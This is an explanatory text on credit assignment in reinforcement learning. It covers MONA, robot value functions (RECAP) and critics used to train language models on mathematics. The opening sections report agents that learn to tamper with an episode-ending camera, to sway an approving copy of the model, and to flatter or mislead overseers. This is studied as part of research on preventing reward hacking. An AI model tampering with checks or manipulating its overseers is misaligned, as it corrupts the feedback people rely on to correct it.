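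The third environment, Camera Dropbox, was a 4 × 4 grid in which the agent was meant to push one box into a hole. Each box pushed in earned a reward of 1, but a camera ended the episode when it detected the first one. The agent could collect the reward twice by interfering with the camera. It did the task as intended when it had accurate approval and a horizon of one step, but learned to interfere with the camera when the horizon was longer.

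Adding noise to the approval made the one-step agent less reliable, and it then needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon still gave good results without tampering. Without any approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon, but it tampered less than with very noisy approval.

To test whether MONA worked only because the agent never discovered how to tamper with the camera, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always did so. MONA removed this behaviour and taught the agent the intended one in about as many steps as training from scratch took. This is good evidence that the change in incentives matters, at least in a small grid world.

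### Approval based on outcomes

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the result was used as approval. The model being trained learned to influence this fixed decision maker, and nationality affected the decisions again. The training still covered only one step, but the approval for that step now depended on the later decision.

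Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend that overseers predict whether an action will help instead of observing what happens. In the safest version, the overseer approves only steps they could use to complete the task themselves. In a less restrictive version, they also approve steps whose benefit they can understand. At the other extreme, an overseer who waits for the final reward and passes it back as approval recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

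### Costs and objections

A one-step agent will miss good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37" by the Go program AlphaGo, which top players first thought was a mistake. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. Farquhar and colleagues presented MONA as preparation for much more capable systems, whose mistakes people may not be able to detect. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, for which they preferred better monitoring.

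A developer can easily measure how much reward MONA gives up, but the same measurements do not reveal reward hacking. In the programming task, hidden tests showed that the agent with the lower score was better. Such tests may not exist in the situations for which Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA.

MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. For example, a chatbot may still flatter its user if flattery earns approval, and an agent may try to mislead the overseer about the action it is taking. Designers must therefore choose steps small enough to evaluate, but smaller steps leave more of the planning to the overseer.

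Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that short-sighted training may not produce a short-sighted agent, because a model can learn to plan in other ways. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes an incentive without guaranteeing good behaviour. An agent could also take the first step of an unwanted plan because that step happens to earn a high immediate reward.

Looking further ahead can make an agent perform worse. In a small task described in the MONA paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Another experiment, with two agents bidding in repeated auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training did not produce stable collusion for MONA to prevent.

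### Learned approval in 2026

In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a policy that already did the task correctly. A real overseer would not have this information. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) trained two simple classifiers to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to tampering, and used the difference between the two predicted probabilities as the approval.

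| Training in Camera Dropbox | Tampering | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, approval from a correct policy | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best run with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the MONA researchers released, so they do not independently replicate the training. The third comes from a run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Heath ran most settings only once.

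The agent with learned approval did not tamper with the camera, but it failed at the task most of the time. Heath acknowledges that an agent this weak has little opportunity to tamper, and that the classifiers may have given it too little guidance to learn anything. Longer training could improve its performance or lead it to tamper. The experiment does not settle whether an overseer that must learn its judgements can guide a one-step agent both safely and well.

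## Robots that predict the time left to success

The one-step agent in Camera Dropbox depended on an overseer who could rate every action. Nobody can rate each of the thousands of small movements a robot makes to fold one shirt. At the robotics company Physical Intelligence, people judge only whether the whole attempt succeeded. The company trains a value function on these judgements to predict how much longer a task will take, and uses changes in the prediction to sort the robot's movements into better and worse ones.

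Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) call this method RECAP in *π∗0.6*. The robot's controller, also named π∗0.6, is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. It sends the robot 50 movement commands per second. The model first trains on tens of thousands of hours of recordings of people controlling various robots. It then practises one task at a time, sometimes with an expert who takes over when it makes a mistake.

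### A cost for every step

The reward is the same for every task:

- 0 at the last step if the attempt succeeded
- −C at the last step if it failed, where C is a large constant
- −1 at every other step

There is no discounting, so the return at any moment of a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. This gives the same straight-line profile as the corridor with a penalty per step.

The penalty C is necessary because the robot stops losing points when it fails, just as it does when it succeeds. Without the penalty, a robot that dropped the cup after 10 seconds would lose about 500 points, while one that served the coffee after 100 seconds would lose about 5,000.

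Tasks differ in length, so Amin and colleagues scale the values of each task by its longest episode so that they fall between −1 and 0. Suppose the longest episode lasts 200 seconds and a failure counts as −1. If the robot has a 90% chance of finishing in another 60 seconds and a 10% chance of failing, the value is 0.9 × (−0.3) + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.37. Removing the risk of failure would raise the value by 0.07, as much as saving 14 seconds. The size of the failure penalty therefore determines how much speed the robot should give up for reliability.

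The value function is a separate, smaller network that receives the images and the command. It learns from Monte Carlo returns. For each image, it assigns probabilities to 201 possible values, and its prediction is the mean of this distribution. In a 200-second task, neighbouring values are one second apart.

A 200-second attempt has 10,000 steps. Monte Carlo avoids the errors that one-step TD could build up over that many steps, but it estimates how long the task takes for whoever made the recordings. The recordings come from people at first, and later from a mixture of people and earlier versions of the robot. Amin and colleagues accept that a Q-function learned from such mixed data could be better in principle, but they chose Monte Carlo because it was simple and reliable.

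### From value to a written label

To judge an action during practice, RECAP looks 50 steps ahead:

advantage = rewards over the next 50 steps + value after them − value now

Fifty steps take one second. If the task goes exactly as predicted, the penalty for the second that passed cancels the one-second drop in predicted time left, so the advantage is zero. The table gives invented examples for a task whose longest episode is 200 seconds.

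| What happens in one second | Change in predicted time left | Advantage | Scaled advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding at the predicted pace | −1 s | 0 s | 0 |
| A quick, clean fold | −3 s | +2 s | +0.01 |
| Hesitation | 0 s | −1 s | −0.005 |
| The arm pulls a finished fold apart | +40 s | −41 s | −0.205 |

Even a level stretch in the value profile therefore indicates that the robot is not making progress. Hesitation is harder to detect than a ruined fold, because a fluctuation of 0.005 in the network's predictions is enough to hide it.

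The method then reduces each advantage to one of two labels, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether it exceeds a threshold that differs between tasks. During practice, Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's latest attempts were positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, only about 10% were. Corrections by the human expert always count as positive.

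The robot's network learns to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the label as part of its input. When it later performs the task, it always receives the positive label. Suppose the recordings contain 100 attempts to pick up a tool. In 70, the robot gripped the tool from above, and 14 of these got a positive label. In the other 30, it gripped from the side, and 24 got a positive label. A network that imitated the recordings without labels would grip from the side 30% of the time. With the positive label as input, the robot's network does so 63% of the time, because 24 of the 38 positive attempts used the side grip.

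The general formula has an exponent β that can strengthen this effect:

new probability ∝ old probability × (probability given "positive" / old probability)^β

The result is 63% at β = 1 and 87% at β = 2. To make higher settings possible, Amin and colleagues left out the label 30% of the time in training, so that the network learned both probabilities. They mostly used β = 1 because high settings could make the robot's movements too aggressive.

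This procedure can make a recorded grip more common, but it can't directly discover a better one. New solutions have to come from random variation in the robot's movements or from the human expert.

### Why the value falls when a shirt comes apart

*π∗0.6* (2025), Physical Intelligence's account of its own project, uses an espresso machine to explain what the value function is for. If the robot grasps the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the coffee) at the wrong angle, it may struggle to insert it later. The value should drop at the grasp, because that was the mistake. A Monte Carlo estimate can capture this drop if the images show the angle and attempts with a crooked grasp tend to end slowly or badly.

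The conference version of *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) plots the predictions for two attempts. In a laundry run that succeeded, the left arm swings up and crumples the folded shirt, and the robot folds it again. In a failed run, the robot opens a fridge to take out a water filter but tips the filter over. Red stretches in the plots mark negative advantage, and Amin and colleagues report that the value function correctly identifies the mistakes. The 2025 version has plots for five more tasks, including box assembly and hanging up a towel, and in some of them the value oscillates for stretches. These are selected examples, so they do not establish how often a drop in value coincides with a real mistake.

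In a successful attempt, the training target rises by 1 at every step, even while the arm is crumpling the shirt. The predicted value still drops in the laundry run because the network fits many recordings at once. A crumpled shirt resembles the shirts near the start of other attempts, when success was still many steps away, so the network predicts a long time for this one too.

### What the robots achieved

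The company tested the robots itself, in the same settings where they had practised, and human raters decided which attempts had succeeded. The main measures were success rate and throughput (successes per hour). The table compares the final model with an earlier version that had learned from demonstrations of the task but had not yet practised.

| Task | Time limit | Effect of practice |
|---|---|---|
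| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 s | Success was already near its maximum, and throughput rose by 50% over two rounds |
| Fold a button-up shirt | 500 s | Throughput more than doubled, and failures fell by about half |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | Throughput more than doubled, and failures fell by about half |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 s | Throughput fell in the first round, and the second brought a twofold improvement |

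The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the button-up shirt. Physical Intelligence also states that the success rate for espresso more than doubled, which is hard to reconcile with the paper. If the rate more than doubled to over 90%, failures must have fallen from over 50% to under 10%, at least a fivefold reduction.

In another test, a T-shirt lay on the table in a position that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing the wrong way. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without human corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

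The T-shirt and shorts results suggest that the choice of value mattered. Nearly all attempts succeeded, so a value function that predicted the probability of success would have been almost flat, while a penalty for every step still favours faster attempts. But the researchers did not train a robot on a different kind of value for comparison.

Amin and colleagues did test other ways of using the same value function. Advantage-weighted regression, which gives more weight to good actions and largely ignores bad ones, produced a slower robot. PPO, the algorithm that RUDDER used on Atari, was stable only when each update was very small, and it performed much worse than RECAP. Both methods used data collected with RECAP, which should have helped them. A good value profile was therefore not enough without a suitable way to learn from it. In the conference version, they add that they did not systematically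 test the number of possible values, the thresholds or the labels for human corrections.

### Progress as a percentage

Many robotics researchers instead predict progress, meaning the fraction of a task that the robot has completed. The term "progress" is also used for other quantities. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) points out that one method may predict the probability of success from a single image, while another estimates a percentage from a video or compares two attempts.

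Generative Value Learning, an early example, needed no training on robots. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) gave a general vision-language model the frames of a video and asked how complete the task was in each. They shuffled the frames because a model that receives them in order can simply give each one a higher number than the last.

The Generative Value Learning paper introduced value-order correlation to score the answers. This is the rank correlation between the predicted values and the true order of the frames. It is 1 if the values always rise and −1 if they always fall. If the predictions for five successive frames are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, one neighbouring pair is out of order, and the correlation is 0.9. Only the order matters, so a rising exponential curve and a rising straight line both score 1. On a large collection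 of robot recordings with written goals, Generative Value Learning did much better than an earlier model, LIV.

The measure works for videos of experts, who rarely have to undo their work. A high score on a clumsy attempt may mean that the predicted values are wrong. Suppose the robot drops an object after the third frame, and the correct values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Their correlation with time is −0.1, while a program that only counted frames would score 1. Ma and colleagues therefore also used low scores to find poor recordings.

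### When time is not progress

The simplest way to train a progress model is to label frame t of a successful recording with T frames as t/T. This assumes that every moment brings the robot closer to the goal. Suppose one robot folds a shirt in 100 seconds. A second robot does the same until second 80, when the shirt slips back to the stage it had reached at second 40. The second robot then continues normally and finishes at second 140.

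| Recording and moment | State of the shirt | Label t/T | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, 40 s | Sleeves folded | 0.40 | 60 s |
| Smooth, 80 s | Nearly finished | 0.80 | 20 s |
| With slip, 40 s | Sleeves folded | 0.29 | 100 s |
| With slip, just before 80 s | Nearly finished | 0.57 | 60 s |
| With slip, just after 80 s | Sleeves folded | 0.57 | 60 s |
| With slip, 120 s | Nearly finished | 0.86 | 20 s |

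Just after the slip, the shirt is in the same state as it was 40 seconds into the smooth recording, and both recordings have 60 seconds left. But the progress label is 0.57 in the recording with the slip and 0.40 in the smooth one, because the label counts the wasted time as progress. Before the slip, the time left includes the 40 seconds the robot is about to lose. This is appropriate for a value function, since a slip is one possible outcome from that state.

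A network that receives single images would average the labels for each state. It would still learn that value drops at the slip, where predicted t/T falls from 0.74 to 0.42 and predicted time left rises from 33 to 73 seconds. A network that receives the whole video can use the elapsed time to predict t/T, and may then miss the slip. *Event2Reward* (2026) describes how a robot trained with a reward based on predicted progress can receive reward while it stalls or undoes its work.

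Repetitive tasks cause a different error. Suppose a robot folds five identical towels and puts each one away out of sight. The middle of each fold looks the same, but the labels are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so a network that takes a single image as input predicts 0.5 every time. Its prediction climbs from 0.4 to 0.6 with each towel and drops back to 0.4 when the robot takes the next one. The end of each fold becomes a false peak, although the robot has done nothing wrong. A value function based on time left has the same problem if its input doesn't show how many towels remain. Amin and colleagues assume that each observation is Markov, but acknowledge that this is not true in general.

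### Teaching a model that progress can fall

An easy way to get falling labels is to play a successful recording backwards, as the progress model ReWiND does. The reversed recording shows a robot undoing a finished task, so the labels go down. But many failures don't look like a success in reverse. A reversed success can't show coffee spilling over a table, for example, because the original recording would have to show the coffee flowing back into the cup.

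*Event2Reward* also trains on real failures, using about 100,000 raw robot recordings that include failed and inefficient attempts. Ordinary time labels from successful runs set the scale, and events in the other runs determine whether progress should rise or fall between two moments. For example, if a robot lifts a cup toward a shelf and drops it back on the table, the moment after the drop should get a lower value than the moment before it.

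*Grana* (2026) divides the task into subtasks and keeps the credit for those the robot has finished. In one example, the robot has completed six of nine subtasks when it loses a screw. It fetches a drill, holds it over the empty hole, puts it back and returns to the screw. The label stays at 6/9 for these 19 seconds, then rises to 7/9 over the next 10 seconds as the robot picks up the screw and inserts it. Labels based on elapsed time would have credited the detour with 51% of the work on that subtask. Counting finished subtasks would also solve the problem with the towels, as long as something keeps track of the count. A model must still learn to predict these training labels.

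Published predictions from other models do fall when something goes wrong. In *Robometer* (2026), predicted progress falls sharply after a robot drops or spills something, and levels off or oscillates when the robot stalls. If the robot smoothly carries out the wrong task, the prediction stays low throughout. In an example from *Motus2* (2026), a robot has to put a phone in a box and close the lid. The value rises to 0.60 once the phone is inside, then falls to −0.26 as the robot repeatedly fails to close the lid. The peak may have been correct, if most runs that get this far end with the lid closed. Four successful and four failed runs are too few to tell whether the prediction was too high or the robot was unlucky.

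A progress model can also find weak parts of successful attempts. The model in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) flagged hesitation, a wrong grasp and movement in the wrong direction. The researchers checked these flags by measuring the robot's path without using the model. The flagged segments were less direct and deviated more from the intended direction. This is evidence that the model detects detours, but some detours are necessary, such as a path around an obstacle.

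*Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (2026) applies a more direct test to a new model and four existing ones, including ReWiND and Robometer. All the models score the same 30 successful and 30 failed attempts at each task. The researchers also marked 100 stretches of successful attempts where the robot went off course, and they count how often predicted progress drops by more than a set amount in those stretches. Unlike value-order correlation, this count gives a model credit for predictions that fall during setbacks. But a model whose predictions jump up and down at random could also score well, so the test also needs a count of drops in stretches where nothing went wrong.

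In the work on π∗0.6, the closest test of whether detecting setbacks leads to better robots is an experiment that left out the robot's own attempts, including its failures and slow successes, and kept only demonstrations and human corrections. The robot became worse at folding T-shirts and shorts. But the robot's network learns from the same recordings as the value function, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from a more accurate value profile and how much came from additional practice.

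## Language models solving mathematics: critics that miss where a solution went wrong

A written solution to a mathematics problem can go wrong in one false sentence among thousands of correct words, and the text after it can look as orderly as the text before. In 2026, researchers compared critics with measured values and found that the usual critics often miss such sentences. A critic for a folding robot, by contrast, receives images in which a crumpled shirt looks different from a folded one.

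### A reward after thousands of tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the usual training on mathematics, each token is an action, and the state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far. A program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. There is no other reward and no discounting, so the value of a partial solution is the probability that the model will reach the right answer from there. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts the length of a solution at about 500 tokens for easy problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems.

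Writing a token has only one result, which is that the text grows by that token. The Q of a token is therefore the value of the next state, and its true advantage is the change in value:

A(sₜ, aₜ) = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

This change averages to zero over the tokens the model might have written, as in the wandering corridor, but a single token can still change the value a lot.

Researchers can estimate the value of a partial solution by Monte Carlo, letting the model finish it many times. With 128 continuations, the standard error is at most 0.044. But the method takes a lot of computation. Eight continuations from each of nine evenly spaced points in a 10,000-token solution add up to about 360,000 tokens, or 36 times the length of the solution.

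### How PPO and GRPO assign credit

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) usually relies on a critic. After the model writes a batch of solutions, PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. To keep the model from changing too much at once, PPO removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than about 20% from its value when the model wrote the batch.

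Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) calculates the advantages by adding up the TD errors that follow a token, with later errors usually weighted less:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ has the same role as in TD(λ). Training on mathematics often uses γ = λ = 1. The intermediate predictions then cancel, which leaves the reward R minus the critic's prediction V̂ at the current token:

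Âₜ = R − V̂ₜ

R is the same for every token in a solution, so the difference in advantage between two neighbouring tokens depends only on the critic:

Âₜ − Âₜ₊₁ = V̂ₜ₊₁ − V̂ₜ

A token gets more credit than the next one if the predicted value rises after it. If the critic gets the direction of that change wrong, the wrong token of the two gets more credit.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and every token in a solution receives the same advantage:

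Â = (R − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight solutions are right, each token in a right solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each token in a wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The table shows an invented solution that fails. For simplicity, each step counts as one action, and half of the GRPO group succeeded.

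| Step | True value | True advantage | PPO, accurate critic | PPO, critic always at 0.5 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the equation correctly | 0.6 → 0.7 | +0.1 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Makes a false claim | 0.7 → 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Simplifies the result | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Writes the wrong answer | 0.1 → 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −1 |

Even with an accurate critic, PPO penalizes the correct first step in this run because its advantage estimate is right only on average. After the first step, 70% of continuations succeed, and the estimate for that step is +0.4. The other 30% fail, and the estimate is −0.6. The average is therefore 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = +0.1. With λ = 0 and an accurate critic, PPO would give the true advantages in every run, but any error in the critic would then distort the average update.

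With λ = 1, a poor critic does less harm. Subtracting the same number from the advantage of every possible token in a state does not change the average update, because the token probabilities must add up to 1. A flat critic therefore makes training noisier but does not bias the average update. This holds exactly only for the first update on a batch, because PPO uses each batch for several updates, and its limit on changes in probability then depends on the size and sign of the advantages.

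### What the critics miss

VinePPO, which Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early sign that critics were a weak point. It replaces the critic's predictions with averages over continuations. Later papers describe it as better at assigning credit but requiring a lot of computation.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, used continuations to check a critic instead. They took 64 solutions by Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, and measured the value at 19 points in each. The measured values often jumped from one point to the next, but the critic's predicted changes clustered near zero and were sometimes in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues call this failure value flattening.

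During training, the critic's average prediction for a solution became a better indicator of whether the solution would succeed, but its predictions varied less within each solution. The critic was learning which solutions tend to succeed, but not where the others went wrong.

Li and colleagues found the same flatness in FrozenLake, a maze with holes and partly random movement. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for falling into a hole or running out of time. As the maze grew, the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate. However, the training settings stayed the same for every maze size, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a larger maze from a shortage of data about each square.

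Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, measured how often a critic's prediction moves in the same direction as the actual probability of success. At five stages of training, an eight-billion-parameter model wrote 512 solutions, and they measured this probability at nine points in each, about a tenth of the solution apart. In one solution, the model correctly found that sin²x = 0, then wrongly claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. The probability of success fell by 0.992, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

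Across all the solutions, the critic predicted the direction of the change in value correctly 50.3% of the time at the first stage and 45.9% at the last, where random guessing would get 50%. Measurement noise accounts for some of this, because when the true value barely changes between two points, the measured direction is random and no critic can predict it. But noise doesn't explain all of it. In a separate test, leaving out changes smaller than one standard error raised an ordinary critic's accuracy only from 50.5% to 51.2%.

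These two studies share six authors, so they are not independent. In *SPPO*, a separate team, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), plotted a critic's predictions for right and wrong solutions to ten randomly chosen problems and some others. The curves for right and wrong solutions overlapped until near the end. They conclude that the critic assigns credit by each step's position rather than its contribution.

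The plots alone don't establish that critics miss changes in the middle of solutions, because they include no measured values. If the model makes its decisive mistake late, the correct values also separate late. The advantage should also shrink toward zero once the outcome is certain. The jumps that Li and colleagues measured are stronger evidence that critics miss these changes.

### Why a critic might stay flat

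With λ = 1, the critic's targets are Monte Carlo returns, so the build-up of errors that hurt the long robot tasks can't be the cause.

Li and colleagues propose two other causes. The first is in the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The critic's target is the same R at every token, so its average squared error over a solution of T tokens splits into two parts:

average of (V̂ₜ − R)² = (average V̂ − R)² + variance of V̂ within the solution

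The second part penalizes any variation in the critic's predictions within the solution. In the invented solution, an accurate critic predicts 0.6, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, and the reward is 0. Its loss is 0.141 + 0.077 = 0.218. A critic that predicts the average, 0.375, at every step has a loss of 0.141.

But the flat critic has this advantage only on a single run. If the model continued many times from the state worth 0.7, the average squared error of a prediction v would be

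0.7(1 − v)² + 0.3v² = (v − 0.7)² + 0.21

This is lowest at v = 0.7 and is 0.106 higher at v = 0.375. The same calculation works for any state, and Wang and colleagues prove in general that the true values minimise the loss. With unlimited data and a separate value for each state, the variance penalty would therefore do no harm.

In real training, data is limited and many states share parameters. After a few hundred tokens, almost every partial solution is unique, so the critic learns about it from a single outcome. A critic that memorised its training data would reach the lowest loss by predicting 1 throughout every right solution and 0 throughout every wrong one, so its prediction would never change within a solution. To learn that a false claim lowers the value, the critic has to recognise similar claims in other solutions. The variance penalty can explain flat predictions only in combination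 with limited data or shared parameters.

The second proposed cause involves those shared parameters. Neighbouring states differ by one token, and the critic represents them almost identically. Li and colleagues measured the parameter change that training on each token would produce. Changes from nearby tokens pointed in nearly the same direction, and the similarity declined with the distance between tokens. Thousands of tokens therefore push the critic toward the same prediction, although they all reflect a single fact, whether the answer was right.

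In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) suggest that an ordinary critic also can't do enough computation. It reads a partial solution and outputs a number in one pass, but checking the solution might take many steps of reasoning. They cite theoretical results showing that, if a widely believed conjecture holds, some value functions need more sequential computation than one pass allows. Those results concern specially constructed tasks, so they don't establish that value functions for mathematics problems need that much.

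In a more direct experiment, they trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed model, and repeated each training run ten times. Larger critics were hardly more accurate than smaller ones, and accuracy varied widely between repetitions.

### Training at three positions

Li and colleagues' remedy, SP3O, keeps PPO but trains the critic at only three positions in each solution, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through. Solutions of at least 6,144 tokens get a fourth position at 95%. The critic still makes a prediction at every token, and its squared error against the measured values fell by 36% at the first position, 11% at the second and 21% at the third.

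The four-billion-parameter actor also improved, with its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rising from 37.6% with ordinary PPO to 45.6%. An eight-billion-parameter model improved less, from 48.5% to 50.5%. Using three to eight positions worked well, but with 16 or 64 the scores fell toward those of ordinary PPO.

One of the control experiments makes the explanation less certain. When Li and colleagues chose the three positions at random, the smaller model scored only 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO. If the positions change from one solution to the next, the loss at three random positions is on average the same as the loss over the whole solution. It would therefore push the model toward flat predictions just as strongly, and should produce a similar score.

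But random positions also avoid most of the repetition between neighbouring tokens, since three random positions are on average a quarter of the solution apart. If repetition were the main problem, random positions should have helped, so the gain must depend on something about the fixed positions.

Regularly covering the end of a solution may partly explain the gap between fixed and random positions. Without the extra position at 95%, the score was 44.1% and the rate of repetitive output rose from 1.1% to 18.3%. Positions at 20%, 50% and 80% gave a score of 44.7%. These differences in score are small compared with the gap between fixed and random positions, which remains unexplained.

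### Adding up evidence

Wang and colleagues changed the form of the critic's predictions. Their method, TPPO (tracking-value PPO), treats each token as evidence about whether the solution will succeed. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

new odds = old odds × P(token | success) / P(token | failure)

Suppose the value is 0.50 and the model writes a token that is twice as likely in solutions that succeed as in those that fail. The odds of success rise from 1 to 2, and the value rises to 0.67. At a value of 0.95, the same token would raise the odds from 19 to 38 but the value only to 0.97.

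Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The TPPO critic outputs one number per token, adds it to a running total, and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function. A change in its prediction therefore carries over to all later tokens unless later numbers cancel it, whereas an ordinary critic makes a fresh prediction at each token.

The critic still learns only from the final outcome. The training signal for each number is the sum of the prediction errors at that token and every later one, so numbers at different positions receive different signals. The numbers aren't guaranteed to match the true ratios in Bayes' rule.

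TPPO's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks was 7.0 points higher than PPO's for the four-billion-parameter model and 8.4 points higher for the eight-billion-parameter model. On one coding benchmark, PPO lowered a newer model's score from 61.9% to 57.6%, while using TPPO instead raised it to 73.1%.

### What caused the gain?

Wang and colleagues also trained several critics on the solutions of one fixed actor, so that only the critics differed. TPPO's critic predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same loss. After they removed the noisiest measurements, the figures were 53.9% and 51.1%. An improvement of two or three points over a critic that is close to chance seems too small to explain a gain of 7 or 8 points on the benchmarks.

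In full training, they report a much larger improvement in another measure. At the last four stages, the sign of TPPO's advantages matched the sign calculated from measured values 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's did. But with λ = 1, the advantage is R − V̂, which is positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one whenever the prediction is strictly between 0 and 1. A critic with such predictions can therefore disagree with the measured sign only where the measured advantage is exactly zero, which happens when every continuation ended the same way as the original solution.

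TPPO and PPO were each tested on solutions from their own actors, and PPO's solutions seem to have contained more of these settled points. At the five stages, TPPO's share of intervals with any measured change in value was higher than PPO's by 2, 14, 15, 20 and 19 percentage points, and its sign agreement was higher by 2, 15, 17, 20 and 19. This close match, which the TPPO paper does not discuss, suggests that the improvement in sign agreement mostly reflects how many solutions were still undecided, so it is weak evidence that TPPO's critic assigned credit better.

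How often a critic gets the direction of change right may be the wrong measure. It gives a change of 0.01 the same weight as one of 0.99, so a critic that detected only the few large drops could be much more useful than its accuracy suggests. The predicted value itself also matters, because with λ = 1 PPO subtracts it from the reward. On competition problems, TPPO's predictions were closer to the measured values than PPO's at every point tested, which could make training less noisy even if the critic often got small changes wrong.

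TPPO also made smaller updates to the actor, which kept more variety in its choice of tokens. Part of TPPO's benefit came from its loss, which is designed for probabilities. An ordinary critic improved with this loss but did not reach TPPO's level, and TPPO with the usual squared error got worse early in training.

One result supports the idea that tracking changes in value helps. With λ = 0, the advantage is the predicted change in value. TPPO still outperformed PPO in a version of this setting that gave all tokens in a segment the same advantage. A more direct test would keep TPPO's critic but use only its prediction at the start of each solution. If most of the gain over PPO remained, tracking could not be the main cause of that gain.

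A method's gain over PPO also depends on how well the PPO baseline performs. The SP3O and TPPO papers start from the same eight-billion-parameter model and report averages over seven benchmarks with the same names. Before training, the model scores 23.6% in the SP3O paper and 23.1% in the TPPO paper. After ordinary PPO, on different training problems, it scores 48.5% and 37.5%. This 11-point difference is larger than TPPO's 8.4-point gain over its own baseline, and TPPO's score of 45.9% is below the PPO score in the SP3O paper.

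### Critics that reason first

Shan and colleagues replaced the ordinary critic with a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving an estimate. In their method, GenAC (generative actor-critic), they instruct the critic to look for progress, errors and confusion in a partial solution, then rate the chance of success from 0 to 10.

A critic needs more than general skill at judging mathematics, because the value of a partial solution depends on which model will continue it. A strong model may notice and correct a mistake that a weak one would miss. GenAC's critic therefore also receives the size and recent success rate of the actor, the model writing the solution. GPT-5, used as a critic with this information but no special training, had an average squared error of 0.129. An eight-billion-parameter critic trained for the task had an error of 0.051.

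The reasoning critic was more accurate than an ordinary one at every size, and its accuracy improved with size. On competition problems it had not trained on, its error was about half as large, 0.025 compared with 0.052. Shan and colleagues also tested how often each critic picked the best of several possible next segments. With two candidates, the ordinary critic was right 60% of the time and the reasoning critic 71%. With eight, the figures were 20% and 33%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

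During reinforcement learning, the reasoning critic receives a reward of 1 − (R − V̂)², so it has the same incentive as a critic that minimises squared error. If the form of the loss made flat predictions unavoidable, this critic should have made them too. Its better results suggest that the problem lies at least partly in what a critic can work out from the text.

The actor improved modestly. With GenAC, it averaged 51.9% over six benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for PPO with a pretrained critic and 50.2% for GRPO. Each round of training used about 2.1 times the computing resources of ordinary PPO. GenAC's lead was still growing late in training, so a longer run might make the extra computation easier to justify.

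### Using the correct answer to find the important steps

*OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) estimates values without a critic or any continuations. During training, the correct answer to each problem is available. For every token in a finished solution, OPPO compares the model's probability for that token with and without the correct answer in the prompt. It treats the ratio of the two probabilities as the evidence in Bayes' rule and adds its logarithm to a running total. The starting value comes from the success rate of a group of solutions, as in GRPO.

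If the ratios were exact, the changes in value along a solution would add up to the reward minus the starting value, just as RUDDER's redistributed rewards add up to the original return. But OPPO has no direct way to measure how likely a token is in failed solutions, so it uses the token's overall probability instead. Suppose the value is 0.50 and a token has a probability of 40% in successful solutions and 20% in failed ones, so its overall probability is 30%. The value should rise to 0.67, but OPPO uses a ratio of 40/30 instead of 40/20 and raises it only to 0.57.

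A larger problem is that showing a model the answer does not have the same effect as selecting solutions that succeed, since a token may become more likely just because it resembles the answer. The OPPO paper therefore uses the estimated changes only to set the size of each token's advantage. The outcome sets the sign, positive for a right solution and negative for a wrong one, and the advantages are then rescaled across the group.

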